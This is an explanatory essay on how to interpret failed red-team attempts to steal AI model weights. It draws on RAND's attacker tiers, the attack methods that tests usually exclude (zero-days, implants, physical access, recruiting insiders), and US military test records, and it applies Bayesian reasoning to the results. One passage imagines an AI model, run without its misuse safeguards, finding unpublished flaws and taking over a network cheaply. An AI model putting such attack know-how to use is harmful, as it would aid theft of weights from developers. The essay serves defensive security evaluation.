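# What a failed red-team attack shows when the strongest attack vectors were excluded

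## Tests of model-weight security and the attacks they leave out

In a red-team test of model-weight security, a developer hires or invites testers to try to steal the weights of a trained AI model it has built. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone with a copy of the files that store them can run it. If the testers fail, the developer may cite that as evidence that the weights are safe. But the testers work under rules of engagement, a signed document that sets out what they may attack, how, for how long and from what starting position. These rules usually forbid several methods that a capable intelligence service would rely on.

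Model weights are worth stealing because a model is expensive to train and cheap to run. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, excluding data and research. A thief avoids all these costs but needs the model's architecture and computing power. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, which may reveal it anyway, and the computing power cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words) of output at the time. The developer can't restrict or monitor the use of a stolen copy, or recall it. By 2024, RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day had leaked irreversibly. The weights of a frontier model run to terabytes, however, which makes their transfer easier to notice.

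### Penetration tests and red teams

The two main kinds of test are penetration tests and red-team exercises, but people use the names loosely. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system in order to find weaknesses. A red team acts as a particular adversary pursuing a goal, in this case obtaining a copy of the weights. The Saudi central bank (SAMA) separates the two by scope for the firms it supervises. In its *Penetration Testing Versus Red Teaming* (2019), a penetration test often examines a single application or system and tries to cover it completely, while a red-team exercise tests the resilience of the whole organisation. Miessler, in *the difference between a penetration test and a red team engagement*, writes that red-team engagements should be campaigns of weeks, months or years, and warns that a customer who orders a "penetration test" may get anything from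 an automated scan to careful manual work.

A penetration test that finds nothing is evidence about one system, whereas a failed red-team attack is evidence about how an adversary would fare. The value of the red-team result depends on how much of that adversary's behaviour the testers could reproduce.

### A scale of attackers and defences

Most of the terms used to describe that adversary come from the same 2024 report. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from government and frontier AI companies, and compiled 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct ways to get closer to the weights. It included a vector if there was evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts reported uses that had never become public.

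The 38 attack vectors fall into nine categories. Four vectors involve running unauthorised code, four involve stealing credentials, four undermine the access control system, and three bypass it, for instance by finding a forgotten and less secure copy. Five are specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers. Three involve unusual access to data or networks, such as wiretaps. The remaining fifteen are less like hacking in the everyday sense: seven involve physical intrusion, three involve attacks through suppliers, and five involve human intelligence, which means gaining information or access through people. RAND judged that in most cases weakness to a single vector can be enough to compromise an organisation, so spending on one category does not make up for a gap in another.

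The report sorts attackers into five tiers of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) and defences into five security levels (SL1 to SL5). Each security level is meant to stop the attacker tier with the same number.

| Attacker tier | Rough size of the operation | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1: likely stops amateurs |
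| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable professional with personal attack tools, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2: likely stops most such efforts |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | SL3: likely stops syndicates and insiders |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people skilled in hacking, human intelligence and physical operations, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources such as legal cover | SL4: likely stops most standard operations |
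| OC5, top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, with access built up over decades | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most top-priority operations |

The tiers are cumulative, so an OC4 operation can do everything an OC3 operation can. They describe operations rather than countries, and the leading cyber powers can run an OC4 operation more than 100 times a year but reserve OC5 for a handful of targets. The definitions of the security levels become more tentative towards the top. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" its attacker, whereas an SL5 system is only one that someone "could plausibly" claim does so. In 2024 RAND thought SL5 was not yet achievable, and some of its experts doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich,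 Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND sequel about protecting research know-how, keeps the attacker tiers unchanged and renames the levels for weights WSL1 to WSL5.

RAND prescribes security testing, with stricter requirements at higher levels. SL2 requires a penetration test by an accredited outside firm. SL3 adds tests of the buildings and of insider threats, and an elite external red team with substantial funding and access to designs and code. At SL4 the testers need experience dealing with intelligence agencies, and SL5 includes an active search for unknown software flaws. So RAND expected testers to try some of the attacks that rules of engagement tend to exclude.

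### The four usual exclusions

An excluded vector is a method of attack that the rules of engagement forbid. The four usually excluded are zero-days, implants, close access and recruitment. RAND scored each vector from 1 to 5 for each tier of attacker and treated a score above 1, meaning a better than 20 percent chance of success, as feasible. It assumed that the victim was an average technology company with SL1 defences, and it counted any step that brought the attacker nearer to the weights as a success. The scores therefore don't measure the odds of stealing a model outright from a well-defended developer.

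A zero-day is a software flaw that the vendor doesn't know about and so hasn't patched. In Operation Triangulation, attackers used four of them to spy on the iPhones of employees at the security company Kaspersky. Finding and using a single zero-day becomes feasible at OC2 and likely at OC3, while a steady supply becomes feasible at OC3 and likely at OC4. RAND treats a steady supply as a different kind of threat because monitoring software and a few layers of defence may hold against an attacker with two zero-days but fail against one with fifty.

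A ban on zero-days rarely means that testers must ignore every unknown flaw, since penetration tests regularly find new ones in the target's own systems. The ban matters for flaws in widely used products. These sell for between $10,000 and $2.5 million each, and a careless test could expose every other user of the product. If the defender's logs capture the attack, the vendor can also write a patch, and the flaw will no longer work against any target that installs it. An unused zero-day can remain secret for years. In an earlier RAND study, from 2017, the median time between an exploit developer finding a flaw and an outsider detecting it was five years.

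**Implants** are hardware or code that an attacker secretly places in a system or its supply chain to gain access later. The SolarWinds attackers used one software supplier to reach Microsoft, Intel, Cisco and many US government departments, including the Pentagon. The scoring has no row called "implants", but the closest attacks it lists, through equipment and through third-party code, become feasible at OC2. That probably overstates what weaker attackers can do with hardware. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated software supply-chain attacks highly at every tier but thought hardware compromise much harder for OC1 and OC2.

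SolarWinds also illustrates why a tester would avoid this method. A developer can consent to an attack on what it owns, but not on behalf of its suppliers or their other customers, who would all receive the same tampered product. Without their consent, the tester would be committing a crime. The method also takes time and money to prepare. According to press reports that RAND cites, the attackers behind Stuxnet, which targeted Iran's nuclear programme, set up several front companies and attacked five vendors, partly to get one mechanic with a USB device into the plant.

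**Close-access attacks** need someone physically near or inside the target's premises. Thieves posing as overnight cleaners fitted keystroke recorders to computers at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank's London office, hoping to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. Even an attacker at the OC1 tier can leave an infected USB stick where an employee will find it. Reaching a sensitive machine in person requires at least OC3, and defeating electronic locks and cameras, or breaking in armed, requires at least OC4.

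The objections to testing close access concern safety and law. A guard who surprises an intruder at night has no way of knowing that the intruder carries a letter of authorisation, and RAND's account of an armed break-in includes drugging the guards and using violence. The developer also may not own the places testers would need to enter, because weights are often stored in a cloud provider's data centre and employees' laptops are often at home. A developer can still let testers try to get into its own offices, which is roughly what the SL3 building tests involve. If the rules allow only this, close access is only partly tested.

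Recruitment means persuading, paying, coercing or placing a person who has access. Ana Montes spied for Cuba from inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade, after recruiters played on her opposition to US policy in Central America. Bribery and extortion become feasible at OC3, where they already score 4, and placing a trained candidate in a job becomes feasible at OC4. RAND argues that people underestimate recruitment because they picture a foreign agent making an open offer. A recruiter can pose as anybody, and can tell an employee who thinks AI is moving too fast that a small favour will slow it down.

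A red team cannot lawfully threaten an employee's family, even under a contract with the employer. Even a fake bribe tests someone who never agreed to it and who may lose their job over the result, and colleagues who hear of it may trust their employer less. Getting an agent hired takes longer than an ordinary red-team engagement lasts. The SL4 measures include milder tests, in the form of occasional integrity tests of staff, but these cover a small part of what a patient intelligence service could try.

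The scores for the main rows behind these four vectors are as follows.

| Vector | What the row scores | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-day | A single zero-day, found and used | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| | A steady supply of zero-days | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Implant | Services and equipment the organisation uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| | Code and infrastructure in the codebase | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
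| | Intentional backdoors in access control | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Close access | Malicious placement of portable devices | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| | Direct physical access to sensitive systems | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| | Evasion of physical access control | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| | Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Recruitment | Paying or persuading an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| | Threatening an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
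| | Placing a trained candidate in a job | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

A test that excludes the four misses attacks that criminals, as well as states, could carry out. In the OC3 column, a criminal syndicate has a better than even chance of succeeding by using a zero-day, going through a supplier or paying a bribe, at least against a company with basic defences.

The exclusions also remove most of the attacks that set states apart from weaker attackers. Nine of the 38 rows score 1 for every tier up to OC3 and higher for a state (the report's text counts eight). Seven of the nine are forms of implant, close access or recruitment, if eavesdropping on a machine's stray emissions counts as close access. The other two are reconstructing a model from its answers and putting financial or legal pressure on the whole organisation.

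These numbers deserve some caution because RAND's experts differed widely about physical access, suppliers, human intelligence and zero-days at scale, though they largely agreed about ordinary hacking. They also agreed less about OC4 and OC5 than about the lower tiers. The evidence is therefore weakest for the methods that testers leave out, and tests that exclude those methods don't improve it.

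### Why government testers hold back

A government team could in principle use some of these methods in a test, because its own intelligence services already have them. Cost matters less to such a team than to a contractor because, as RAND points out, a state can use a capability many times once it has built it, and each further operation costs far less than the capability itself. The deterrent for a government is the risk of losing the capability altogether. An exploit that crosses a developer's network may be recorded in its logs, and an implant that an engineer finds may expose a whole family of implants and perhaps the supplier who helped. A spy service that takes this risk to steal a rival's weights gains the weights themselves, while a tester gains only a report.

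The United States has a formal process, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for its own operations. An agency can also share the benefit of a secret without revealing it. The National Security Agency knew of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful code-breaking technique, by 1974 and used it to strengthen a public encryption standard without explaining why. Researchers outside government published the technique only in the late 1980s. Until then, anyone who tested a cipher with only public methods was unknowingly leaving out this attack.

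Written, signed rules of engagement at least make the omission visible. The developer knows that skilled people tried to steal the weights and failed, and knows which methods they were not allowed to use. What can the developer conclude from that failure if the rules barred the best methods?

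## Working out which attacker was tested

A failed attack is evidence of how well a system holds up against the attacker that was tested, so a reader has to identify that attacker before drawing any conclusion. The tested attacker is the adversary the test actually represented, given its tools, time, access and exclusions. It is often weaker than the adversary named in the report's title. A team may set out to play a foreign intelligence service, but if it has only three weeks, public hacking tools and no permission to attack the cloud provider, it represents a weaker attacker.

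Working out which attacker was tested usually takes more than one document. PTES's *Pre-engagement Interactions*, part of a guide that penetration testers wrote for their profession, separates the scope, which defines what the testers will attack, from the rules of engagement, which define how. The test report records what happened, which may differ from the plan. For example, the rules may allow six weeks, while the report shows that the testers spent two of them waiting for a laptop.

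### A form with six lines

Six facts are usually enough to rebuild the tested attacker.

| Line | What to write down |
|---|---|
| 1. Methods | Tools and techniques the testers could use, those the rules barred, and the phishing stories the developer approved |
| 2. Effort and skill | Person-months of work, calendar time from first attempt to last, and the testers' experience |
| 3. Starting position | Outside the network, near the equipment, or inside with an account; any passwords, code or design documents the testers received |
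| 4. Off-limits targets | Suppliers, cloud hosts, staff, buildings, and systems too fragile to attack |
| 5. Defenders | Who knew about the test, and whether anyone was watching and responding |
| 6. End of the test | The furthest point the testers reached, and whether a security control, a defender, a rule or the clock stopped them |

The reader can then describe the attacker in one sentence, such as "The attacker was a small outside team with public tools and one month to work." This is better than a label like "advanced threat" because anyone can check it against the six lines.

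The rules of a test may allow a method but restrict how testers use it. PTES advises testers to get every phishing story approved in writing. It also notes that most successful attacks rely on bait such as pornography, Viagra and free iPods, some of which an employer may refuse to send to its staff. A test that allowed phishing may therefore have left out bait that works for real attackers. Physical tests raise the same problem, and the PTES questionnaire covers details such as whether testers may pick locks and whether the guards carry weapons. A team that may walk through an open door but may not pick a lock doesn't represent an intruder who would pick one.

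**Effort and skill.** The form needs to record person-months, to measure labour, and calendar time, to show how long the attacker could wait. Eight people working for six weeks put in about as much labour as one person working for a year, but the attacker with a year can wait for a careless new employee to join or for somebody to publish a flaw in the company's firewall.

**Starting position.** Testers who begin with an account or a network diagram have an advantage over an outsider who has neither. This can make the tested attacker more capable than the rest of the form suggests, so a reader should look for help given to the testers as well as restrictions on them.

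**Off-limits targets.** Hosting companies, like suppliers, must give their own consent to a test. PTES notes that some cloud providers require their own request forms and approval beforehand. Even with approval, the test may cover only the customer's part of the service. PTES tells testers to warn customers that an assessment of a hosted website will not find flaws in the underlying infrastructure, which an attacker might still exploit. For a developer whose model weights are stored in a rented data centre, that infrastructure may be the most important target.

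Security staff who know the dates of a test can watch more closely than usual, which makes the attack harder than a real one. The attack is easier than a real one if nobody responds to alarms during the exercise. If a report states only that the defences "held", readers can't tell whether the result overstates or understates how well they would resist a real attack.

A firewall that blocks every attempt has resisted an attack, but a time limit only restricts the attack, and a rule that makes testers turn back prevents it from taking place. Under the PTES guidance, the customer decides in advance what testers may do after getting into a machine, including whether they may try to crack the passwords stored there. If password cracking isn't allowed, the testers stop where a real attacker would continue, and the report may still list the outcome as a failed attack.

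The goal belongs on this line too. PTES suggests that testers prove they reached sensitive data without taking it, for instance with a screenshot of the file permissions. A test of weight security run this way would leave out the removal of several terabytes of data, a step that defenders have a good chance of noticing.

### The American weapon tests

An unusually detailed public record of such limits comes from the US military. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined reports on cybersecurity tests of selected weapon systems from 2012 to 2017. It also interviewed the military's test organisations, the National Security Agency (NSA) and officials from nine weapon programmes. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) reports that testers found flaws that could prevent a weapon from carrying out its mission in nearly all the major programmes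 that reached operational testing in those years. One two-person team gained initial access to a system within an hour and full control within a day.

Although most of these attacks succeeded, the case is useful here because GAO recorded what the testers could not do. Those restrictions hardly matter when an attack succeeds, since an adversary without them would have done at least as well. But they would have limited the testers just as much if the weapons had withstood the attacks.

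The Pentagon sorts adversaries into four tiers. A "nascent" adversary has little or no organised capability and knows only what is public. A "limited" one can use publicly available tools against easily accessible, unencrypted networks. A "moderate" one has customised malicious software and can get into more isolated networks. An "advanced" one may run long, complex operations that combine several sources of intelligence, and may learn the target system in detail. In the test reports that GAO reviewed, testers tended to portray nascent to moderate threats. They generally left out the advanced tier, which is the closest to RAND's OC4 and OC5, although the weapons being tested were meant for use against states in that tier.

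Testers also had little time. Officials told GAO that most assessments lasted from a few days to a few weeks, and in one case outside factors cut the test to 41 hours, about one working week. The officials thought a determined adversary could spend months or years on the same target. Because time was limited, testers looked for the easiest way in and didn't search for others. A developer who fixes everything in such a report closes the routes the testers found first but may leave others open.

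The nine seconds testers took to guess an administrator password, GAO's best-known detail, is weak evidence about security. One Pentagon test official objected that the time needed to break a password is a poor measure of security, because a few hours and a few days are the same to an adversary who has months. The objection also applies to failed attacks. If a control holds throughout a three-week test, that is little evidence that it would stop an attacker who can spend three months on it.

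The tests that GAO reviewed excluded or limited several routes of attack. One weapon relied on its contractor's corporate networks, which the team was not allowed to attack. Another team could not use classified networks to reach the weapon, and several tests restricted or simulated connections to outside systems. None of the tests covered counterfeit parts, which could carry implants. An AI developer is in a similar position when its weights depend on a cloud host or an equipment supplier that hasn't agreed to the test.

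One result resembles the situation of a developer whose red team has failed. GAO describes a weapon system that satisfactorily kept out remote users but not insiders or "near-siders". In the Pentagon's terms, an insider has permission to use the system and physical access to at least part of it. A near-sider has physical access without permission, like a visitor on a tour of a warship. Suppose the rules for that test had barred close access and recruitment, as rules for commercial tests tend to do. The testers would have attacked remotely, failed, and reported that the system was secure, even though insiders and near-siders could still have got in.

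Some programme officials complained that the tests were unrealistic because testers received more information and access than an adversary would have. The test organisations and NSA officials dismissed this, saying that real adversaries don't face the testers' limits on time and money, and that the extra information brings the team closer to a moderate or advanced threat. Their reply is convincing where the information saves time. A network diagram can replace weeks of reconnaissance, and a reader should count those weeks as part of the test. But it can't replace a method that the rules forbid. If the team isn't allowed to enter the building, the test doesn't show whether an intruder would succeed, even if the team has perfect diagrams.

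One red team worked for several weeks without the defenders noticing, and another went unnoticed while deliberately making noise. On one system the intrusion alarm detected the testers, but the operators ignored it because it was always red. When defenders missed an attack, the testers told them about it in order to assess their response. The entry for defenders can therefore change during a test, and a quick response praised in a report may have come from people who had just been told about the attack.

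GAO also found officials who were confident in systems that nobody had tested. They cited the security controls they had installed, although test teams routinely found such controls badly set up and defeated them. A failed attack is better evidence than a list of controls, but officials who are already confident may take it as confirmation that every control on the list works, including those no tester reached.

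### The gap between red teams and states

A longer test with fewer restrictions would still fall short if the testers were less skilled than the adversary they were playing. The Pentagon's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), has complained about this for years. Its *FY19 Cybersecurity* chapter describes a widening gap between the military's red teams and the states they imitate. DOT&E monitored more than 60 cybersecurity tests across 36 programmes in fiscal year 2019, and in most of them the simulated threat was much weaker than an advanced adversary. It warned that unrepresentative tests could give commanders and network owners a "false sense of confidence".

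The NSA had certified these teams, and several imitated adversaries' software and methods well. Even so, DOT&E judged that most of them operated at the moderate level or below and that none could routinely operate at the level of an advanced state. Some had lost so much expertise that DOT&E could no longer use them effectively. A commercial firm that claims to have imitated an advanced state for an AI developer should therefore explain how it did so.

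The shortage persisted in fiscal 2022, when DOT&E reported that a lack of money and staff still limited its ability to test against teams portraying states. A year later, DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* described red teams that had lost many of their experienced operators, partly because private employers paid more. Intelligence agencies also classify what they know about advanced adversaries so highly that even the government's own testers could not fully imitate them.

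The 2023 account also shows how much depends on time and on which systems the testers can reach. Ordinary exercises and tests lasted one or two weeks, but DOT&E also ran "persistent" operations, in which teams worked inside military networks for much longer. One involved three red teams and lasted about six months. The extra time let the teams explore quietly and find entry points they might otherwise have missed. The Pentagon had not been able to assess commercial clouds independently, because it had limited access to the providers' proprietary infrastructure. It had enormous buying power and contracts that required such assessments, so an AI developer may find them even harder to arrange.

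At most of the commands DOT&E assessed in 2023, the outer defences were effective, but defences against an attacker already inside were often lacking. Red teams that got inside generally succeeded. DOT&E thought a persistent adversary was highly likely to get through any outer defence, given enough time. A short test that ends at the perimeter can therefore produce excellent results on a network whose defences would fail soon after the first successful phishing email.

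The office's more recent reports are less blunt. *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025) summarised the fiscal 2024 report as saying that testers lacked the facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate major weapons against emerging technologies, including cyber warfare. The cyber assessments chapter of DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) covers more than 70 assessment events and doesn't repeat the warning about false confidence. It says that red teams are finding it harder to gain and keep access and need more resources.

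The defences may have improved, or the testers may have fallen behind. DOT&E's reports support both explanations, since they describe better detection at several commands and the loss of skilled operators. A failed attack on an AI developer is ambiguous in the same way, which is why the form includes the testers' experience. It helps to know whether the same team has recently broken into comparable companies, because a team that fails everywhere provides little evidence about any one target.

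According to the 2025 report, commands were still cautious about simulated attacks that might disrupt their training, although they allowed controlled, low-impact ones. But close access was a regular part of the programme. Teams carried out nine missions to test physical security and found weaknesses at multiple facilities that made attacks on the networks possible. If a developer bars close access at its own offices, the form should therefore record that as a choice.

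The supply of such evidence may be shrinking. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports GAO's finding that staff cuts at DOT&E had left gaps in expertise, for example in electronic warfare. The office had 173 weapons on its oversight list in May 2025 and removed 90 of them after an order from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Some were removed because their programmes had been cancelled or merged, and others because they were judged to no longer need oversight.

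### The form for an invented developer

Suppose an AI developer hires a respected security firm to try to steal its weights. Eight testers work for six weeks and fail. The developer's completed form looks like this.

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Methods | Publicly known flaws only; phishing allowed, with stories the developer approved; zero-days, implants, close access and recruitment barred |
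| 2. Effort and skill | Eight experienced testers for six weeks, or 12 person-months |
| 3. Starting position | Remote, with no accounts, passwords or internal documents |
| 4. Off-limits targets | Suppliers, the cloud provider's own systems, all buildings, employees' homes and personal accounts |
| 5. Defenders | Security staff on normal duty and unaware of the test; two senior managers knew |
| 6. End of the test | No foothold; the six weeks ran out |

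A foothold is control of any account or machine inside the developer's network, however minor. The testers never got one, so they never got close to accessing the weights.

The tested attacker was a group of eight skilled outsiders who spent six weeks trying to get in over the internet with published flaws and inoffensive phishing. Plenty of criminals work in roughly this way, so the developer has reason to be pleased that the group failed.

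This group is harder to place on RAND's scale. An OC2 attacker is one professional working for several weeks. Six weeks would be 1.5 person-months, and the red team put in eight times that. An OC3 syndicate has ten professionals working for several months. If that means at least three months, the syndicate puts in at least 30 person-months, and the red team had at most 40 percent of that labour. By effort alone, the test falls between the two tiers.

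The test ranks lower when judged by the methods it allowed. The rules barred single zero-days and attacks through purchased equipment, both of which RAND scores as feasible for an OC2 attacker. They also barred leaving behind an infected USB stick, which even an OC1 amateur could do. The test therefore didn't fully cover any of RAND's five tiers. It represented a large amount of OC2-style work through the two routes that remained open, and the developer should describe it that way instead of choosing the nearest tier number.

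The ban on unknown flaws is stricter in this example than in many real tests. A tester who noticed a new mistake in the developer's own login page could not use it, though many penetration testers would consider finding such mistakes the main part of their job. A reader who sees "no zero-days" in a set of rules should therefore check whether the phrase covers only widely used products or also the target's own code. Testers can still do most of their usual work if it covers only widely used products. If it also covers the target's own code, they can do little more than check whether the developer installs its updates.

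The last line of the form limits the result most. Because the testers gained no foothold, they exercised only the outer defences. They didn't test whether an ordinary employee's account can reach the weights, whether anyone would notice terabytes leaving the network, or whether the stored files are encrypted. The form doesn't show whether these controls are excellent or as weak as those on military networks in 2023, where red teams that got past the perimeter generally succeeded.

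Changing a single line would make the test represent a very different attacker. If the testers had started with a junior employee's account, the same six weeks would have represented a group that had already tricked or bribed someone. If the security staff had known the dates, the result might partly reflect two weeks of unusual alertness. If the testers had stopped because they reached a supplier's system, the developer would have learned that there is a path through that supplier, but not whether it leads to the weights.

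### How the excluded attacker changes over time

The form also needs a date, because the set of attackers who can find and use zero-days may change from one year to the next even if the rule barring zero-days stays the same.

In 2017 these flaws were scarce and long-lived. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart's RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, the source of the five-year median given earlier, examined more than 200 zero-day exploits (code that uses such flaws). The exploits had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years after discovery. About a quarter lasted less than 1.5 years, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. Once someone had found a usable flaw, writing a working exploit took a median of 22 days.

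Ablon and Bogart also estimated that, over a year, outsiders independently found and disclosed about 5.7 percent of the flaws in a given stockpile. An agency with fifty zero-days would therefore lose about three a year. The true rate of rediscovery may have been higher, because public data omits cases where a rival service found the same flaw and kept it secret. Still, the figures are consistent with a small number of experts searching a very large amount of software and seldom looking in the same place. If so, a ban on zero-days excluded attackers who employed such experts or could afford to buy from them.

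An AI system that found such flaws cheaply would end this scarcity. Suppose that a model can use unpublished flaws to take over a simulated company network without human help, for $200 per run.

The same six lines apply to this imagined result. Suppose the model started with an ordinary employee's account, faced no active defenders and ran without its safeguards against misuse. Its success would be better evidence of what could happen after an attacker gained a foothold, a stage the invented developer's own test never reached. It would not show that the model could gain a foothold at that developer, where the attack began outside and security staff were on duty.

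Even so, the cost would matter, because an OC1 amateur's budget would pay for five such runs, yet RAND rates even a single zero-day as beyond an amateur's ability. Much of the difference between the tiers is money and expert labour. If a model could do the research for a few hundred dollars, the main remaining barrier would be getting a capable model without its safeguards, which is very different from recruiting a hundred specialists.

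Even with such a model, not every amateur would have a supply of zero-days. A simulated network is easier to attack than a real company whose staff respond, and a flaw in one company's configuration is worth less than a flaw in a product that millions of people use. Defenders could also run the same model on their own systems, which would probably raise the rate of rediscovery above the 2017 figure and shorten the life of old stockpiles, including those of intelligence agencies. This would shift the advantage from attackers who hoard flaws for years to those who can find a new one when needed.

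Defenders benefit only if they can install fixes quickly, and the military evidence on that is discouraging. In its 2019 report, DOT&E said that new flaws were appearing faster than the Pentagon could find and patch them, and that attackers could turn most of them into working attacks within 30 days. It concluded that complete patching was probably unachievable. Faster discovery by either side would add to the backlog of unpatched flaws.

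This matters even for a test that allows only known flaws, because the list of known flaws grows every week. The invented developer's red team could use any flaw that was public during its six weeks. If a vendor announces a serious flaw in the developer's remote-access software a week after the test ends, even the weakest attackers can use it until the developer installs the patch. The rules would have barred the testers from trying it, because it was still a zero-day during the test.

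The invented developer's entry on the form for the ban on unknown flaws can therefore go out of date even if its wording stays the same. In 2017 the ban would have excluded mainly states, their suppliers and the richer criminals. If anyone with a few hundred dollars could run a model like the one in the example, it would also exclude people with less money and far less skill than the eight testers who failed.

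## How far a failed attack should change the estimate

If a team with weak tools breaks into a system, a better-equipped team could have done so too. But a failed attack by the weak team is mainly evidence about whether that team, or anyone weaker, can break in.

A restricted red team succeeded in June 1997, in a US military exercise called Eligible Receiver 97. Kaplan (2016), in *Inside the NSA's Shockingly Successful Simulated Hack of the U.S. Military*, describes how 25 members of an NSA red team attacked the Defense Department's networks while playing North Korean and Iranian hackers. Lawyers barred the team from using the NSA's top secret equipment and limited it to hardware and software that anyone could buy. The organisers set aside two weeks, but the team penetrated the entire defence network within four days. On the first day it got into the National Military Command Center, which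 would transmit the president's orders in a war. Many computers had no password, and some others used "12345".

The ban on secret equipment made this result more alarming. The Pentagon could conclude that a hostile service with such equipment would also get in, even without knowing what the equipment could do. Martelle (2018), in *Eligible Receiver 97*, quotes the team's chief targeting officer as saying that the team used only about 30 percent of what it could have. While inside the networks, the team also found real intruders with French internet addresses.

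If the team had failed, the generals would have learned that 25 skilled people with commercial tools and three and a half months of preparation could not get in within two weeks. They still would not have known whether the team could have got in with the secret equipment.

Inferring from a successful attack that stronger attackers would also succeed assumes that they can do everything the tested attacker can. This is true by definition for RAND's tiers, but it may not be true in a real test. In Eligible Receiver, NSA staff searched the rubbish for passwords, one of them inside the Pentagon. A foreign service may have far better malware but nobody in the building, so the passwords from the rubbish are weaker evidence about that service than the remote break-ins are. The team also got a password by phoning an intelligence office and posing as the IT department, and a foreign service could easily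 do the same. One phase, the attack on power grids and emergency phone lines, was only a tabletop game, so it is not the same kind of evidence.

### A calculation with three states

Bayes' rule gives how much the estimate should change. For each state the system might be in, it multiplies the prior probability (the estimate before the test) by the chance of the actual result in that state, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1.

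A system may be vulnerable to both the tested attacker and the stronger one, only to the stronger one, or to neither. This assumes that the stronger attacker can break any system the tested attacker can. Suppose that before the test a developer gives these three states probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and that the red team succeeds 80 percent of the time against a system in the first state and never against the others. These numbers are invented, but the pattern they produce is general.

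| State of the system | Before the test | Chance that the attack fails | Product | After a failed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls to the tested attacker | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.167 |
| Resists the tested attacker, falls to the stronger one | 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.667 |
| Resists both | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.167 |

The failed attack raises the probability that the system resists the tested attacker from 0.5 to 0.833, but it raises the probability that the system also resists the stronger attacker only from 0.1 to 0.167. By far the most likely case is now that the system resists the tested attacker but not the stronger one.

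A success would have reduced the developer's estimate of the chance of resisting the stronger attacker from 10 percent to zero, which is not a dramatic change either. Eligible Receiver had such a large effect because its audience had been less worried. John Hamre, who became deputy secretary of defense that July, had told the NSA's director a few weeks before the exercise that the subject gave him a headache. After hearing the results, he asked the assembled generals who was in charge of fixing the problem, and nobody was.

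The 80 percent figure matters as much as the priors. If the red team would break into a vulnerable system only 20 percent of the time, a failure lowers the first state only from 0.5 to 0.444 and raises the third from 0.1 to 0.111. Developers seldom know this success rate, though they could measure it roughly. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo describes checking bathroom scales by weighing three copies of a one-pound book on them. A developer could check a red team similarly, by planting a weakness of known difficulty and seeing whether the testers find it. The check would work only for the kinds of weakness the rules let them exploit.

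### Repeating the test

Repeated failures of the same attack can raise the probability that the system resists the stronger attacker from 0.167, but never above 0.2. If each new test is independent and again has an 80 percent chance of success against a system in the first state, the probabilities of the three states are 0.038, 0.769 and 0.192 after two failures, and 0.008, 0.794 and 0.198 after three. The first state soon becomes negligible, but the third remains one quarter as probable as the second, as it was at the start.

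This happens because the tested attacker always fails in both of the remaining states, so its failure doesn't change how likely one is relative to the other. The ceiling of 0.2 is the developer's original estimate of how likely a system that resists the tested attacker is to resist the stronger one too (0.1 divided by 0.5). A hundred tests under the same rules wouldn't change that estimate.

Medicine has had the same problem with repeated studies. Mayo describes how many studies found that hormone replacement therapy appeared to protect women from heart disease, before a large randomised trial found that it raised the risk. In the earlier studies, the women who took hormones were also healthier, better educated and less obese than those who didn't, and repeating the same kind of study could not reveal this. Similarly, if a developer's red team fails every year under the same exclusions, the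 result replicates well but still doesn't show whether the excluded attacks would succeed.

### A bound that needs no prior

The priors in the table are opinions, and a sceptical reader may prefer a method that doesn't use them. If *n* independent attempts each have the same probability *p* of success, the chance that they all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound on *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), the value at which this chance drops to 5 percent.

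| Failed attempts, with no successes | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Shortcut, 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | too crude to use |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

The first row is correct, although it looks absurd. An attacker who succeeds 95 percent of the time still fails one time in twenty, so a single failure can't rule that attacker out at this level of confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the shortcut to surgeons who have more than 30 cases. Some surgeons were reporting that a new keyhole operation had no complications when they hadn't performed it often enough to see one.

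The two methods give very different results for the same test, entirely because of the prior. In the three-state example, the chance that a second attempt of the same kind would succeed is 0.167 × 0.8, or about 13 percent. The bound allows any chance up to 95 percent.

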